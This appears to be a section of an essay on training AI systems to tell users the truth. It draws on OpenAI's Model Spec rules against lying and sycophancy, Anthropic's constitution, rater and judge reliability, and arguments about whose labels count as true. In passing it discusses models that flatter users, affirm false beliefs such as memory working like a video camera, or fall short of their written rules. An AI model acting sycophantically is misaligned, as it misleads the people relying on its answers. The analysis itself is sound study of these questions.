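Developers can define honesty themselves instead of leaving it to raters. OpenAI (2025) publishes rules for its models in its Model Spec, and the rules on disagreeing with users have changed over time. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". On its own, that default would give a model little reason to correct a user who believes that memory works like a video camera.

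*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic". The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not want its assistant to be "a sponge that doles out praise". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI compares its models to a "high-integrity human assistant" who helps users make their own decisions without steering them towards an agenda.

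OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later changes. In October 2025, the company added examples of responding to users who are in distress or hold ungrounded beliefs by "acknowledging feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas". In August 2026, it clarified how a model should handle "false or unsupported premises". For example, a user who asks how long the brain keeps its recordings assumes that it makes recordings.

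Anthropic takes a similar approach. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on measuring whether models follow their developers' rules, describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution" of behavioural principles, with a focus on being "helpful, honest, and harmless".

A written rule lets a developer require a model to correct a popular error even if most raters would prefer that it didn't, and outsiders can read and criticise the rule. But a rule against lying is weaker than it seems, because it forbids only insincere statements, and a model can sincerely say something false. A model that has learned from its training text that memory works like a video camera isn't lying when it says so, and neither is the juror who sincerely believes the same thing.

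The definition of a lie may also need adjusting for machines. In experiments on making models more honest, researchers at Anthropic counted a response as dishonest if it contained a lie. They noted that their definition of a lie differs from the everyday one, which typically involves an intent to deceive. Their definition avoids the difficult question of whether a model can have such an intent.

In the February 2025 version, "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" were also user-level rules, which are defaults that OpenAI says users and developers can explicitly override. This makes sense for someone who wants a model to play a dishonest character in a story.

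Models do not always follow the rules written for them. OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests to measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. Telling a model to be truthful may not be enough either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that a model trained to continue text will respond to "tell me the truth" with whatever usually follows those words, and people mostly say them when they expect a lie.

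To train a model on the rule, somebody has to decide which answers comply. A human judge who believes that memory works like a video camera will think the false answer follows a rule on accuracy and the true one breaks it. An AI judge may have learned the same error. So the developer has to test judges, like raters, on questions that most people get wrong.

### Who decides what is true

A natural objection is that this only replaces one consensus with another. To say that most people are wrong about memory, the developer has to rely on psychologists, who are also a group with shared beliefs. If every "true" label is some institution's opinion, a system trained on those labels tracks that institution's opinions.

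In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose institutions to judge whether AI systems meet standards of truthfulness, but worry that political interests could take control of these institutions. A government that decided which answers counted as true could have every system repeat its propaganda.

These are good reasons to be careful about who assigns the labels, but they don't make all labels equally bad. Suppose the specialists are right on 95 of 100 questions and the public is right on 30. Training on the specialists' answers would teach a system 5 errors instead of 70. The specialists' opinion is a consensus, but it can still track truth in the sense used here. One way to check is to look at whether the institution has changed its position after an experiment went against it.

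Developers can also limit how much depends on any one institution. They can publish the evidence behind each label, let outsiders challenge it, and use several bodies that judge independently. Where the evidence is unsettled, they can reward answers that say so. Relying on outcomes and proofs requires some trust in whoever records them, but much less trust in anyone's judgment.

None of this settles moral and political questions, which may have no correct label. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that training models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality". OpenAI's first *Model Spec* (2024) had already said that rules are the wrong tool for deciding how to approach controversial topics. But a rule that suits arguments about abortion doesn't suit the question of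 how memory works, even if people are equally angry about both.

### When people want something other than truth

Even if developers can find out what is true, people may want AI systems to tell them something else. Most people approve of a lie that spares a dying man useless pain, and many students recommended the experience machine to Boris. If people prefer comfort or agreement, a developer that trains systems to contradict them might seem to be imposing its own values.

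However, someone who prefers a false answer usually does so because she thinks it is true. A juror who approves of the video-camera answer wants to judge the witness correctly, and would probably choose the other answer if she knew the facts. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish people's actual preferences from those they would have if fully informed and reasoning well. Rewarding a correction the juror dislikes may therefore serve her preferences better than rewarding the error she approves of. Dale and Saad also point out that human preferences are an attractive target partly because researchers already know how to measure them, which doesn't make them the right target.

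The objection is stronger when someone would still prefer the false answer after learning that it was false. The weight that preference deserves depends on who bears the consequences. Dale and Saad see little wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its owner's preferences if the assistant can't significantly affect anyone else, but they don't think one person's whims should govern a system that could shape humanity's future. A juror's assistant falls between these cases, because a comforting answer about the witness could send the defendant to prison.

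Developers can respect many of these preferences without rewarding falsehoods. If a patient says she doesn't want to hear her prognosis, a system can leave it out without telling her she is healthy.

### Whether evolution discredits the dislike of dissent

One might think that developers can ignore people's dislike of dissent if it exists only because it helped their ancestors' groups hold together. This is an *evolutionary debunking argument*. Dale and Saad illustrate such arguments with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief may still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, natural selection likewise shaped our values without regard to what is really valuable, so those values are unjustified.

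If jurors get angry at dissent because anger once kept groups together, their anger at the accurate dissenter gives them no reason to think she is wrong about memory. If the anger instead evolved to protect people from misinformation, it might be some evidence that she is wrong, because people who were often fooled would have done worse.

It works less well against valuing agreement. People may also value truth only because true beliefs helped their ancestors survive, so an argument that discredits every evolved value would discredit valuing truth too. Dale and Saad call arguments against all our values "arguably the least plausible", since it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs. Anyone who wants to discredit only valuing agreement has to explain why its origin is worse than the origin of valuing truth.

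It also depends on what kind of value social agreement is. Dale and Saad note that an evolutionary argument couldn't debunk the rules of etiquette, because our attitudes determine what counts as good manners. If contradicting people bluntly is rude, it is rude however we came to think so. Developers could then train a system to correct people politely, but the evolutionary argument would give them no reason to leave the error uncorrected.
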